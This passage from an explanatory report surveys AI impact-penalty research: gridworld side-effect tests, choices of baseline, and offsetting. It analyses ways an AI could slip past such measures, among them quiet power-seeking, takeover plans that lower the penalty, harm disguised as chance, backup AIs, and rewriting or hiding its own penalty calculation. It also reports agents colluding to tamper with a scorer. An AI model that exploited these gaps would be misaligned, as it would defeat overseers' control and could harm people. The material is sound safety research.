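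The agents were simple learners that kept a table of values for every state and action. Each trained for 10,000 episodes, with random exploration falling to zero over the first 9,000. The experimenters measured what the designers really wanted with a performance score that the agent never saw. The score was 1 for the desired behaviour and 0 for the undesired one, averaged over 20 runs. For each penalty, the experimenters tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best performance. A score of 0 is strong evidence that the penalty is faulty, because none of the eight weights produced the desired behaviour. A high score is weaker evidence that the penalty works, because outside a toy world nobody has the true performance score to tune the weight with.

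In the sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person eats the sushi if it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square. It can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt, so it loses no reward by interfering. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, leaving the sushi alone most of the time. With the starting-state baseline, agents penalized using relative reachability or attainable utility scored 0 because they took the sushi off the belt. With either inaction baseline, agents scored close to 1 under every measure.

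Unreachability did not cause interference even with the starting-state baseline, but this is weak evidence in its favour, because the agent can't get back to the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty stays at its maximum. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a post about the experiments, compares this constant penalty to a penalty for movement. On AXRP, Krakovna called the result an artefact of the gridworld.

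In the vase world, a belt carries a vase that breaks if it reaches the end of the belt. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off, and the episode lasts 20 steps. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98. With the fixed inaction baseline, discounted unreachability and discounted relative reachability scored 0 because the agent took the vase off, collected its reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break. All measures performed well with the starting-state baseline, in which the vase is whole, and with the stepwise baseline, which includes the rescue once it has happened.

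Two further worlds tested other faults. In one, the agent has to push a box aside without trapping it in a corner. In the other, it can disable its off switch. Put together, the four tests give this picture for the fixed inaction baseline:

| Measure | Leaves the sushi | Keeps the vase safe | Keeps the box movable | Leaves the off switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | yes | no | no | yes |
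| Unreachability, undiscounted | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Relative reachability, discounted, losses only | yes | no | yes | no |
| Relative reachability, discounted, all changes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses only | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, all changes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Attainable utility, losses only | yes | sometimes | yes | no |
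| Attainable utility, all changes | yes | no | yes | yes |

No version passes all four. The experimenters attribute the "sometimes" to learning that had not fully converged. The undiscounted measures that count only losses keep the vase safe because an agent that has rescued the vase could still break it later. It has lost no options, so the penalty is zero and there is nothing to offset.

Twenty billion questions can't avoid the problem this way, because it counts a difference whether or not the agent could reverse it. Nobody ran it in these worlds, but we can calculate what to expect. Suppose the only variable is whether the vase is whole, and in the baseline it breaks at step 4. An agent that rescues the vase and leaves it alone differs from the baseline at steps 4 to 20, which is 17 steps. If it puts the vase back so that it breaks at step 7, it differs at only three. The totals are 50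 − 17μ and 50 − 3μ, so offsetting scores higher for every μ above zero. Raising μ past about 17 only stops the agent from rescuing the vase at all.

Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All’s Well That Ends Well*, tested something closer to a non-indexical measure, a penalty based on the distance between states. They proved that its total size depends only on the agent's final impact, and they report that in a range of gridworlds it prevented side effects while letting the agent finish its task. As Naiff and Goel write it, the penalty at each step is

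γd(next state) − d(current state)

where d is the distance from the baseline. Added up with the usual discounting, the terms in the middle cancel and leave γᵀd(final state), assuming the agent starts at the baseline. So the measure repays the agent for everything it undoes before the end. With the fixed inaction baseline, an agent that breaks the rescued vase in time gets its whole penalty back.

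No tests of offsetting or interference appear to have been published in 2025 or 2026. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) adopts the stepwise baseline for the reasons given in 2018, to avoid penalizing one action several times and to give inaction no penalty. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes the research on side effects using papers from 2017 to 2020.

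### Which effects should an agent undo?

Krakovna at first concluded from the vase world that the stepwise baseline was simply better, but she later changed her mind because people want some offsetting. In her example, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and if the door stays open, wind or burglars may get in. The door is shut in the fixed inaction baseline, so the agent has a reason to close it. With the stepwise baseline, the door is already open once the agent has opened it, so closing it counts as a new impact.

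Rollouts don't solve this, just as they didn't give the agent driving towards a pedestrian a reason to brake. They also make the penalty depend on the order of the work. Suppose an agent builds a power plant, and the only listed variable is whether the river will be polluted. If it builds the plant and then fits the filters, the projection changes twice and the penalty is 2. If it fits the filters first, the projection never changes and the penalty is 0, though the river ends up clean either way.

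A defender of the stepwise baseline can answer that the agent should choose plans that have little impact at every stage, such as fitting the filters first, so that it never has to judge which effects to cancel. This works when such a plan exists, but an agent that has to open the door to reach the shop doesn't have one.

Krakovna's post, published under the name Vika, presents this as a trade-off. The fixed inaction baseline catches delayed effects but rewards every kind of offsetting. The stepwise baseline rewards no offsetting, even when offsetting would stop a harmful effect the agent has started. The starting-state baseline avoids this trade-off in the vase world but causes interference.

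She proposes returning to the fixed inaction baseline and using the task reward to prevent the bad kind of offsetting. In the vase world, the agent could get 1 for every step at which the vase is whole, instead of 50 for rescuing it. With the single vase variable, each extra step with a whole vase is then worth 1 − μ, so the agent keeps the vase safe for any μ below 1. She also told AXRP that she had become less keen on the vase test because its reward was partly at fault. In the first version of that world, the agent repeatedly took the vase off the belt and put it back to collect the reward each time. She stopped this by letting the belt carry the vase out of the agent's reach.

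Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, doubted that the remedy would work for tasks that matter. People want a cure for cancer because of everything that follows from it, including longer lives and what people do with them, and no reward function can list all of that. An agent rewarded for producing a cure could produce one that met the reward function's definition and then make sure that nobody could use it. This would return most variables to the baseline without killing anyone. Krakovna agreed this was a problem and said she had no good answer. She thought the measure might need information about human preferences to tell wanted consequences from side effects.

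Her fallback, which she called "a bit hacky" on the podcast, is to restart the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives a task reward. After the rescue, the default becomes a world in which the vase is off the belt, so breaking it counts as impact. This requires a reward that comes only when the agent has achieved something, with no smaller rewards along the way. It also brings back part of the stepwise fault, because side effects from before the restart become part of the default. If the agent left the front door open and then earned its reward at the shop, it would have no reason to shut the door when it got home. She would therefore add rollouts at each restart, so that the agent still incurs a penalty for the later effects of an open door and has a reason to close it on the way out.

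Naiff and Goel look for a compromise by limiting how long the comparison runs. At each decision, the agent chooses a plan for a fixed number of steps and compares it with doing nothing for the same period. Within that window, the agent has a reason to undo its own changes, such as by closing a door it opened. It has no reason to reverse changes made before the window. They think this second property matters more, because other people may have built their plans around a change that is years old. Demolishing a bridge ten years after building it would return the river to its baseline but cut off everyone who had since moved to the far bank. The drawback is that the comparison misses effects delayed beyond the window.

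### Answering for what other people do

Alex Turner studied the same conflict, focusing on interference. He calls an agent "clingy" if it avoids certain effects and also stops people from causing them. He thinks this happens partly because the agent models people as objects in the world, so it treats their choices as consequences of its own.

In one example, a machine pushes a vase to the left, which puts it within a person's reach, and the person decides to break it. If the machine had done nothing, the vase would still be whole. A fixed inaction baseline therefore counts the person's decision as the machine's effect, which gives the machine a reason to keep the person away from the vase.

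Turner's remedy compares two simulations at every step, one in which the machine makes its next move and one in which it stops just before. The machine is responsible for an effect only if the effect occurs in the first simulation but not the second, and also occurs in the end. Because of the last condition, a machine that pushes a vase off a table and catches it isn't blamed for the break that would have happened if it had stopped halfway. Turner says the remedy also keeps the machine from being blamed for the person's choices. It is a thought experiment, and it assumes that the machine can identify every agent in the world and predict them all perfectly.

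The remedy has a drawback that Turner thought might be unavoidable. An agent that isn't held responsible for what people do can threaten or coerce them into acting for it, while one that is held responsible has a reason to take away their freedom to act. He saw no neutral way to distinguish an agent that forces someone at gunpoint to break a vase from one that does something harmless, after which the person decides to break a vase. A non-indexical measure with the fixed inaction baseline makes the agent responsible for everything. This prevents it from avoiding the penalty by acting through other people, at least for the variables on the list, but leaves the risk of clinginess.

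Krakovna was less sure that this risk follows, because putting people in stasis would itself be a very large effect. A machine penalized for people's reactions might therefore avoid undue influence over them instead. In the table of car owners, the crude version fits her view, since stopping all purchases drew a larger penalty than leaving people alone, but the subtle version doesn't, since the AI talked 15 households out of buying a car and received no penalty. Turner replied that he didn't know how to count "stopping humans from having effects" as an effect without creating a strong incentive to offset.

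## What can the agent do that the measure does not register?

The penalty can stay low while an agent becomes dangerous or does damage. This happens when a change touches no listed variable, when the baseline world contains the same change, or when the agent alters how it calculates the penalty. These cases differ from offsetting and interfering with people, where the agent is responding to a penalty that has registered a change. The gaps and the replies to them rest on argument, and no experiment with a non-indexical measure appears to have tested them. The worked figures in this section are added illustrations.

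### Power that moves no variable

Twenty billion questions measures changes in the world but not abilities. Armstrong and Levinstein picture its variables as the axes of a very high-dimensional space. The baseline is a point in that space, and the penalty keeps the world inside a box around it. They hope everything inside the box is safe.

An agent can do a lot of preparation on its own computer without the measure registering it. Suppose a paperclip AI works out the passwords to a country's power grid. The grid runs as before, so nothing the measure tracks changes. The AI can also write the program for a second agent and leave it on its own disk. The AI could now black out the country, but its penalty is zero. An attainable utility measure would probably penalize the AI at this point, since the passwords allow it to achieve more.

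If the AI went on to use the passwords, the blackout would disturb many variables. Because R covers the whole future, it penalizes a plan that ends in a blackout from the moment the AI considers it. R therefore misses the most when the AI holds power that it does not expect to use. People still have reason to worry about such power, because a thief could take the passwords, or a new owner could give the AI another task with a weaker penalty.

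Armstrong and Levinstein concede that an AI that already controlled the world could hold the variables at any values it chose. The penalty therefore has to stop the AI before it gains that control.

In the comments on *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Yudkowsky said he thought a huge penalty covering the whole world would produce an AI that exerts a great deal of power, for instance by using nanotechnology on a massive scale to keep everything on its default course. Christiano answered that the AI can always do nothing. If the task is worth at most 1, designers therefore need a measure that reliably gives massive nanotechnology a penalty of at least 1, while giving some useful plans a penalty smaller than their reward.

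Whether a measure does this depends partly on how it combines different moments. Suppose an honest paperclip AI disturbs the variables by 0.001 a day for 10,000 days, while a takeover disturbs them by 5 on a single day, after which the AI holds every variable at its baseline.

| Plan | Sum over all days | Largest disturbance on any day |
|---|---|---|
| Make paperclips honestly | 10 | 0.001 |
| Take over, then hold everything at the baseline | 5 | 5 |

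If the penalty is the sum of the disturbances, the takeover gets a smaller penalty than honest work, because the AI uses its control to remove even the small disturbance that honest work would cause. With μ at 0.05 and a task worth 1, the takeover scores 0.75 and honest work scores 0.5. If the penalty is the largest disturbance, the takeover still scores 0.75, but honest work scores almost 1.

Armstrong preferred to base the penalty on the largest disturbance, because nothing the AI did after a takeover could then lower it. A commenter pointed out that if people use the AI for anything, the world 100 million years later will look very different, however well things go. The largest disturbance is then high for every plan, and a takeover may add nothing to it. The commenter suggested giving later differences exponentially less weight, but slow damage would then count for little.

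Capping the task reward makes the AI easier to deter. *The mathematics of reduced impact* gives the example of an AI whose reward grows with the number of paperclips, up to a thousand. If it can expect 990 from an ordinary factory, taking over the world gains it at most 0.01 in reward. With μ at 1, any disturbance above 0.01 on the way to power outweighs that gain. Armstrong hopes the AI will decide that a takeover isn't worth the risk for so little.

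Armstrong also argued that quiet routes to power would be hard to find. He was certain he could find a loophole in any wish for immortality, but he wouldn't know where to begin with a few million constraints. A commenter replied that not knowing where to look for exceptions doesn't count in a design's favour. The commenter guessed that an agent much cleverer than the people who wrote the constraints would have about a 1% chance of getting round them on each attempt, so at a few days per attempt it would probably succeed within a year. Armstrong thought that toy problems could test the idea.

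### Effects beyond the list's reach

Any list of variables has limits in space, time and detail. The most distant of Armstrong and Levinstein's examples is the rotation speed of Io, a moon of Jupiter. An agent that built a factory on a remote asteroid would be penalized for the rocket launch but perhaps not for the factory.

The time limit matters more. Christiano discussed a simple version of the measure that covers only the world outside a sealed box, and only for the next hour. People would destroy the computer after half an hour, keep its answer, and read it once the hour was over. The AI could send out machines that wait for the hour to pass and then take over. Christiano thought it would be quite hard to do this without a predictable effect outside the box, but the measure would register the plan only if it covered that effect.

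The measure can miss small changes because the list records rounded values. If a reservoir is certain to be 90% full and the list records its level to the nearest 10%, an agent can lower the level to 86% without penalty.

The best reply is that anything harmful must eventually reach the people it harms, and when it does, it will probably disturb some variable on a long and varied list. A factory that never affects anything beyond its asteroid does no harm on Earth. If the factory sends machines to Earth in 30 years, they will disturb the variables then, and the AI will count that disturbance in advance if it foresees it and the comparison runs that long. This reply deals with distance fairly well, but the measure offers no protection against harm that arrives after the comparison ends.

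### Harm disguised as chance

Because the weather magnifies tiny differences, a measure that compares the positions of individual air molecules would count the atmosphere as completely changed under every plan. Once that part of the penalty has reached its maximum, it no longer affects the AI's choice between plans. The AI can then send a storm anywhere without increasing the penalty.

Tests on a weak AI might not reveal the fault. A weak AI models only a few consequences of each action, so its penalty still differs between careful and careless plans. A stronger AI may work out that everything it does affects everything else, and the penalty then stops restraining it.

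Armstrong and Levinstein avoid this by counting only differences that the AI can foresee, so a storm it causes deliberately counts, but one it causes by accident doesn't. If a storm is equally likely to hit any one of 100 coastal towns and the AI steers it into one of them, that town's probability of being hit rises from 0.01 to 1, a difference of 0.99.

Weaker steering is harder to detect. The AI could raise the chance that a disaster hits one town from 1% to 5%, a difference of only 0.04. If it did the same with 200 separate storms, floods and fires, the expected number of disasters in the town would rise from 2 to 10, but no single disaster's probability of hitting the town would have changed by more than 0.04. The measure would register this only if its list of variables included the total number of disasters in the town.

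A common objection is that this approach confuses what the AI knows with what it does, so an AI might be free to release a poison as long as it didn't know who would be hurt. Measuring totals also addresses much of this objection. If the poison will kill everyone in one of a thousand villages, each village's risk rises by only 0.001, but the AI can foresee the total number of deaths and is penalized for it.

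Totals don't help when the AI doesn't know whether an effect will be good or bad. Suppose a chemical will either raise a lake's fish stock by 10 tonnes or lower it by 10, with even odds, and a simple test would show which. The expected change is zero, so if the penalty is based on expected values, the AI can release the chemical without incurring one. After the test, the penalty for releasing it would be 10 whatever the result, so the AI has a reason not to run the test.

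Two of Armstrong and Levinstein's proposed measures could handle this case. Their importance measure could include the background fact that the chemical kills fish. A comparison of whole distributions would also register the change if the fish stock were normally steady. Both depend on the designers including the right fact or variable.

### Another machine that would do the same

Armstrong noticed a different gap, called the backup problem, which arises when another AI would do the job if the first one stayed idle.

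Suppose two AIs, A and B, can each pump water from a lake to some farms. Each gets a reward of 1 for the water that passes through its own pumps, and supplying the farms empties the lake. If either AI does nothing, the other does the whole job. A compares the world in which it works with the world in which it does nothing. The lake is empty in both, so A's measured impact is zero, and so is B's by the same comparison. Together they empty the lake without a penalty, though it would still be full if neither had run.

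The backup doesn't have to be perfectly reliable. If there is a 99% chance that B would take over, A's expected impact on the lake is 0.01. With μ at 10, A scores 1 − 10 = −9 if it is the only AI, and 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 if B is standing by.

The loophole works under the fixed inaction baseline only if B already exists on the baseline date, for example because someone else built it. A can't create the loophole by building B, because the baseline world would contain no B, just as it contains no subagent.

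If designers renew the baseline for each task, A can build its own backup, B, during the first task, and B will be part of the baseline when the second task begins. Krakovna's suggestion to restart the baseline after each reward has this weakness, as does the limited comparison window that Naiff and Goel propose.

Designers could penalize A during the first task for what B makes possible during the second. But then A would be planning to keep its penalty low across many tasks. It might, for example, install a weather-control system during the first task so that its later work disturbed the weather less, or influence its programmers to give it tasks with less impact.

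The usual account of the backup problem also assumes that B would step in. If B has the same penalty and can see that A has stopped, B knows that the lake will stay full unless it starts its own pumps. Pumping would earn B 1 and incur a penalty of 10, so B would refuse. If A can predict this refusal, A's own impact is no longer near zero.

The loophole therefore works only if there is a backup without such a penalty, or if two AIs have to act without seeing each other. In the second case, each may pump or hold back, depending on which it expects the other to do.

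### Many AIs with a large joint effect

Armstrong and Levinstein raise the more general risk that a series of low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. They suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, for example by having it calculate its impact as if the others were off. In the lake example, A would then compare an empty lake with a full one and find an impact of 1.

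*High impact from low impact* (2015) describes how two AIs can together cause an effect that neither expects. People want to aim a laser at an asteroid, so they ask one AI for the horizontal coordinate and another for the vertical one. Each AI assumes that the other's signal will fail, so it expects the laser to miss and treats its own answer as harmless. With both coordinates, the laser destroys the asteroid. The post proposes this as a way to do something useful, but two AIs could cause harm in the same way.

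| Situation | Impact if only this AI is idle in the baseline | Impact if each AI assumes the other is off |
|---|---|---|
| Either AI can empty the lake | 0 | 1 |
| The laser needs both AIs | 1 | 0 |

A designer could compute both figures and use the larger. But with more AIs, a full check would have to cover every combination of the others being on or off, which means 1,024 comparisons for ten others.

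*High impact from low impact* also warns that an AI told to assume another AI is off could build a subagent that behaves well if the other AI is off and wildly if it is on. The other AI is actually on, so the subagent would behave wildly.

Neither baseline in the table catches small effects that add up. Suppose each of 500 AIs warms a river by 0.01 degrees. Each one's impact is 0.01 degrees whether or not the others are running, but together they warm the river by 5 degrees. Indifference gives the AIs no reason to plan a joint effect, but it doesn't stop this one from accumulating. Designers would have to divide an overall limit among the AIs, which requires knowing how many there will be. Armstrong and Levinstein call indifference a patch for a particular issue, and they caution that people may stop patching a design before it is safe because they can't think of any more reasons why it is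 unsafe.

Running many AIs can also make each one look less important than it is. *The mathematics of reduced impact* considers the public reaction to the first successful low-impact AI, which could itself be a large effect. Armstrong suggests, among other things, committing to a million different experiments so that no single run matters much. The total reaction would be no smaller, but the penalty for each run might well fall, because the other 999,999 runs would provoke much the same reaction without it.

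### Operators who press the switch again

An AI can also act as its own backup. In Armstrong and Levinstein's design, the baseline is a world in which the start signal fails. *Humans get different counterfactuals*, a post they cite, describes two possible reactions to this failure. People might be embarrassed and turn the AI on anyway, or they might conclude from such an unlikely event that all their models are wrong and behave erratically.

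Suppose there is a 95% chance that the operators restart the machine within an hour. Most baseline worlds then contain the same AI doing the same things slightly later. If the AI is certain to empty the lake whenever it runs, and the lake otherwise stays full, the two probabilities are

P(lake empty | signal works) = 1

P(lake empty | signal fails) = 0.95

The difference is 0.05 instead of 1. Designers who knew the restart probability could compensate by multiplying μ by 20. If a restart were certain, the difference would be zero and no value of μ would help.

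The erratic reaction causes the opposite problem, because the baseline is then a world in which people behave strangely, and an AI that kept the world close to it could be highly disruptive. Making the signal less reliable would make a failure less shocking, but the operators would still want to restart the machine.

Armstrong and Levinstein refer to methods in other posts for both problems but do not give the details in their paper. Counting only the worlds in which the signal fails and nobody restarts the machine might mean comparing the AI with worlds that are unusual in other ways, for example because the laboratory has burned down. It might work better to have a failed signal also destroy the machine. The operators would then have to build another, so the baseline would stay free of the AI for longer.

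### An agent that calculates its own penalty

Because the AI computes R itself, it might also lower its penalty by changing the calculation. Suppose a takeover would earn 1 and has an R of 5, with μ at 1. The takeover then scores 1 − 5 = −4, so the AI does not attempt it. If the AI replaced its probability estimator with one that always gave the same probabilities with and without the AI, R would be zero and the takeover would score 1.

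The stability argument is that the AI wouldn't do this because it has to judge the replacement using its current estimator. That estimator predicts that the altered AI would take over the world, so the plan to make the alteration has an R of 5 and the AI rejects it.

This argument works only if R is defined abstractly, as Armstrong and Levinstein ask. If R were defined as the output of a certain module, the AI could correctly predict that the altered module would output zero, so the plan to alter it would incur no penalty even by the AI's present standards.

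A definition can also leave out part of the calculation. The paper gives the example of input processing, the step that prepares raw data for the estimator. Suppose this step turns camera images into a list of objects. If the AI changed it so that people no longer appeared on the list, the estimator could no longer predict harm to anyone, even though its own code would be intact. The stability argument covers this change only if the definition of R includes the original processing step. Other parts of the AI may also make implicit probability estimates that the designers have overlooked.

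Sense data raise a similar problem because, as *The mathematics of reduced impact* acknowledges, the measurements might all be hackable. An AI that cares about the reported size of an economy only has to control the report. The post suggests estimating each variable in many different ways, or giving the AI a good enough model of the world that its beliefs are about the economy itself. An AI with such a model would gain nothing by falsifying a report, since it would still know that the economy had changed.

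One commenter thought this requirement hid most of the difficulty. An AI meant to preserve the amount of iron in the atmosphere might instead preserve a sensor reading or its own estimate. The commenter argued that if designers could make it preserve the actual amount of iron, they would have done much of the work needed to make an AI act on human preferences. Armstrong replied that iron and position are strictly easier to define than human values. Even if he is right, designers still have to connect the AI's goal to the iron itself. He also agreed that the method probably fails if the AI lacks a decent model of the world.

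The loose definitions that make twenty billion questions practical add to this risk. If a variable is the signal on one wire from the Shanghai exchange, an AI that controlled the wire could send plausible closing prices whatever had happened to the exchange. With billions of variables, it would have to forge a great many signals, and it could still incur the penalty while gaining control of the wires.

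METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI's agents worked together on ways to fool or tamper with an automated scorer. An impact penalty would be part of an agent's own goal, so the stability argument might protect the penalty even though it can't protect an external test. But the argument doesn't apply if training produces an agent that treats the penalty as another external score.

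Armstrong and Levinstein have a deeper doubt about the stability argument. A utility function gives each outcome a fixed value, while R compares two probability estimates and can change when the AI learns something. The penalty for releasing the chemical rises from 0 to 10 after the test on the fish. An AI that had decided to release the chemical would want to hide the test result from its later self, or rewrite itself so that it never recalculated R.

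The AI researcher Steve Omohundro has claimed that, in general, an agent whose goal is not a utility function will try to change that goal if it can. The task reward u may be stable, but subtracting an unstable penalty from it makes the whole goal unstable. Armstrong later argued that a non-indexical penalty is an ordinary reward function. That argument applies to penalties that depend only on the state of the world, but not to a penalty that depends on the AI's estimates.

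The original set-up in *The mathematics of reduced impact* largely avoids the conflict between earlier and later selves. A "master" AI takes a single action, which is to write the source code of a "disciple" that then does the work. The master estimates the penalty once, before it acts, and has no later decisions for new information to affect. But if the disciple does harm that the master didn't foresee, the master cannot act again to stop it, and the disciple has a reason to stop only if the master wrote one into its code.

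## How is useful work let through, and what gets through with it?

An impact measure strict enough to block every effect also blocks the agent's task. Designers can lower μ, the weight on the penalty, until the agent acts, or they can exempt particular effects from the penalty. Either method may also let through effects they didn't intend to allow. Nobody appears to have tested these methods with a non-indexical measure. The worked figures in this section are, as before, illustrations added for this report.

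### Lowering μ until the agent acts

Armstrong and Levinstein worry that designers who gradually lower μ from a very high value could see no change for a million steps, and that at the next step the agent could skip safe behaviour and go straight to dangerous behaviour. This can happen with only three plans.

| Plan | u | R | u/R | Score at μ = 0.25 | Score at μ = 0.19 | Score at μ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
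| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Modest | 0.3 | 2 | 0.15 | −0.2 | −0.08 | 0.1 |
| Drastic | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

The agent does nothing until μ falls to 0.2, and then it chooses the drastic plan. The modest plan beats doing nothing only when μ is below 0.15, and by then the drastic plan scores more than 0.25. No value of μ makes the agent choose the modest plan, so lowering μ in smaller steps would not help.

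A plan beats doing nothing when u − μR is above zero, or equivalently when μ is below u/R. So as μ falls, the first plan the agent carries out is the one with the highest u/R. A safe plan comes first only if it earns more task reward per unit of impact than every dangerous plan.

If u can't exceed 1, designers can check this without listing every plan. When every dangerous plan has at least k times the impact of the modest one, the modest plan comes first if k is above 1/0.3, or about 3.3. In the table, k is only 2.5. If the drastic plan had an R of 20, k would be 10, and the agent would choose the modest plan for any μ between about 0.039 and 0.15.

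Designers can still miss that range. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that if designers lower μ by a fixed step, the agent may always jump from inaction to unsafe behaviour. If they start at 1 and subtract 0.14 each time, they go from 0.16, where the agent does nothing, to 0.02, where it chooses the drastic plan. Halving μ each time would work if they start above the range, because the top of the range is almost four times the bottom.

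All this depends on a measure that gives dangerous plans a much larger R than useful ones. The published formula for twenty billion questions can't always do this, because its R never exceeds 1. If the modest plan has an R of 0.4, no dangerous plan can have an R more than 2.5 times as large.

If R had a hard limit of 3, the agent would choose the modest plan in the table, which has the highest u of the plans within that limit. But the designers would have to know to set the limit between 2 and 5, and the agent would have no reason to reduce its impact any further once it was within the limit.

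Armstrong and Levinstein's main objection to tuning is that there may be no safe value of μ, because the public reaction to anything the AI did could itself be a large effect. Suppose the reaction adds 20 to the R of every plan except doing nothing. If the drastic plan's own R is 20, its ratio falls from 0.05 to 0.025, while the modest plan's falls from 0.15 to 0.014, so the drastic plan now ranks first.

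Tuning also can't correct a measure that counts the wrong things. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an AI runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. Say one reaction releases 10 tonnes of oxygen, while another makes the same amount of product and releases 2 tonnes of poison. The AI prefers the poison at any μ above zero, unless μ is high enough to make it shut the plant. A longer list of variables would include the poisoned fish, but the designers would still have to weight the fish heavily enough relative to the oxygen. The same penalty would discourage the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so at no cost.

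### Leaving the AI's message out of the penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein think people can describe the good they want from an AI much more easily than all the harm they want to avoid. They therefore propose exempting specific effects. The simplest exemption covers the content of the AI's message, O. The penalty becomes

R = max |P(V|X, O) − P(V|¬X, O)|

where V is again the list of world variables and X means that the AI started. The measure now compares worlds that contain the same message. For this to work, every message must be possible without the AI, so a separate device sends a random one whenever the AI is off. Such a device would type any particular 100-letter message less than once in 10¹⁴¹ attempts, but, as with the failed start signal, the comparison doesn't depend on how rare the condition is.

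Suppose O is the recipe for a drug. In both sets of worlds, people read the recipe, make the drug and recover. Their recovery adds nothing to R, so the AI has no reason to offset it. If the AI also copied itself onto outside computers, the penalty would apply, because a random device that happened to type the same recipe would not have done that.

But the exemption covers everything that follows from the message, good or bad. If the message persuades its readers to start a war, the war happens in both sets of worlds. The exemption also weakens the protection against subagents. The fixed inaction baseline normally contains no subagent, but if O is a program that people decide to run, it runs in the comparison worlds too. Armstrong and Levinstein accept that the message can still be very dangerous. They aim to block the AI's other routes to influence, so that the message is the only remaining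 risk.

### Conditioning on a later success

A narrower exemption depends on whether the message turned out to be useful. Armstrong and Levinstein first put something else in the box that can send a coherent message when the AI is off, such as a person, a chatbot or an emulation of a human brain. A sensible message is then no longer a sign that the AI was on. But the AI could minimise its penalty by imitating the chatbot perfectly, which would make it no more useful than the chatbot.

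They get round this with an announcement, A, that people make later if the advice has worked. In one version, the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random choice replaces it if the AI is off. A is the announcement that the recommended stock did better than all the others, so P(A|¬X) is 1/1000. The penalty compares only worlds in which people make the announcement:

R = max |P(V|X, A) − P(V|¬X, A)|

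If the AI can pick the winner 60% of the time, it raises the chance of success 600-fold without penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein call this a "probability pump", because the AI makes likely what could have happened anyway. The comparison also limits how the AI may succeed, since sabotaging the other 999 companies would make the world look very different from one in which a random choice had won.

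Making A, the announcement of success, the AI's goal would be very dangerous, because the AI could bring about the announcement without the success. Armstrong and Levinstein consider A safe as a condition, because an announcement made without the AI is a good sign of real success. Whether it is a good sign depends on how likely real success is. Suppose a random message had a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a cure and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of leading to a false claim of one. Then 99% of the comparison worlds would contain a false claim, and an AI that really found a cure would be penalised for making the world differ from them. This is one reason to follow their advice that P(A|¬X), the probability of the announcement without the AI, should not be too low. That advice restricts the method to successes that people could plausibly have had by luck.

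The formula also leaves out every world in which the advice fails. If a financial scheme makes its owners rich 60% of the time and wrecks the economy otherwise, R compares only the successes. Designers could add a second penalty that compares the failures with and without the AI, although this is not in the paper.

### Two AIs and one laser

In the asteroid scheme, two AIs each supply one coordinate for a laser. Each is designed to consider only worlds in which the other AI is off and the laser misses. An AI that escaped or hid something dangerous in its coordinate would change those worlds and incur a penalty.

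The scheme lets through anything that is harmless while the other AI is off. Each AI plans for a future in which the asteroid strikes, so it might borrow a fortune to buy computers, as long as its lenders wouldn't want the money back before the impact. The loan counts as harmless because the asteroid would ruin the lenders in that future whether or not they made it. But the asteroid doesn't actually strike, so the lenders survive and lose their money.

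The AIs also must not find out about each other. If they are mobile robots, each may see the other at work while having to act as if the other were off. It would then need increasingly complicated explanations for what it saw. Armstrong and Levinstein expect each robot's behaviour to become undefined, and doubt that it would still aim the laser with low impact.

They therefore consider letting each AI program a robot while the AI still assumes that its partner is off. The program would use general concepts, such as not taking over the world, which should still apply when the partner is on. *The president didn't die*, one of Armstrong's posts, describes the general problem of how to extend an AI's good behaviour in one set of circumstances to the opposite circumstances without defining good behaviour.

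The robot might treat aiming correctly as a high-impact act once its partner is on, and refuse to do it. A subagent that behaves well only while the partner is off is a more serious problem. Armstrong and Levinstein illustrate this problem with the concept "if the partner is off, nothing happens; if it is on, a nuclear war starts", which has no impact in the only worlds that count in the AI's objective.

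The concept looks artificial, but it is hard to write a rule that excludes all such concepts. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the same point with the word "grue", which describes things that are green if people first examine them before a certain date, and blue otherwise. Until that date, every emerald examined is both green and grue, so the observations fit both words equally well.

*High impact from low impact continued* suggests building a test into the AI's goal. A hypothetical superintelligence reads the AI's output and tries to work out whether it was affected by the partner being on or off. If the superintelligence can't tell, the robot presumably behaves the same way in both cases, and the penalty has already made it safe in one of them. But the same behaviour can have different effects. A correct coordinate or half the recipe for a poison is harmless alone but powerful in combination.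 Armstrong says the idea still has flaws.

A more technical attempt appears in *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact*, where Armstrong requires the robot's program to use only "natural" yes/no variables. Write B for the event that the partner is on, Z for a variable and E for the available evidence. Z is natural if the quantity

log [P(B and Z|E) × P(not B and not Z|E) / (P(B and not Z|E) × P(not B and Z|E))]

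varies little as the evidence changes. The quantity is zero when Z and B are independent, and far from zero when they are closely linked.

Suppose the chance of a nuclear war is w and does not depend on the partner. For the variable "there is a war", the fraction inside the brackets is always 1, so the quantity stays at zero. For "either there is a war or the partner is on, but not both", the fraction is ((1 − w)/w)². It is 9,801 when w is 1% and 1 when w is 50%. Any news that changes w also changes the fraction, so the test rejects the variable.

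Armstrong also requires that switching on the partner change the probability of any combination of the variables by at most a factor of 100. The program can't refer to seeing another robot at work, because that would be almost impossible with the partner off. The laser can still be aimed correctly, because doing so reduces the odds of a strike by a factor of only about 10.

In the comments, a reader objected that Armstrong's rule really limits how far the probability of a major event can rise, and that a 100-fold rise is not safe for something like nuclear war, because a risk of 0.1% could become 10%. Armstrong suggested lowering the limit to 2 and exempting a later announcement that the asteroid had missed, but wrote that he was not sure the idea was sound. The exemption again conditions on success and ignores the worlds in which the asteroid hits.

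### Pink cars and replicating paint

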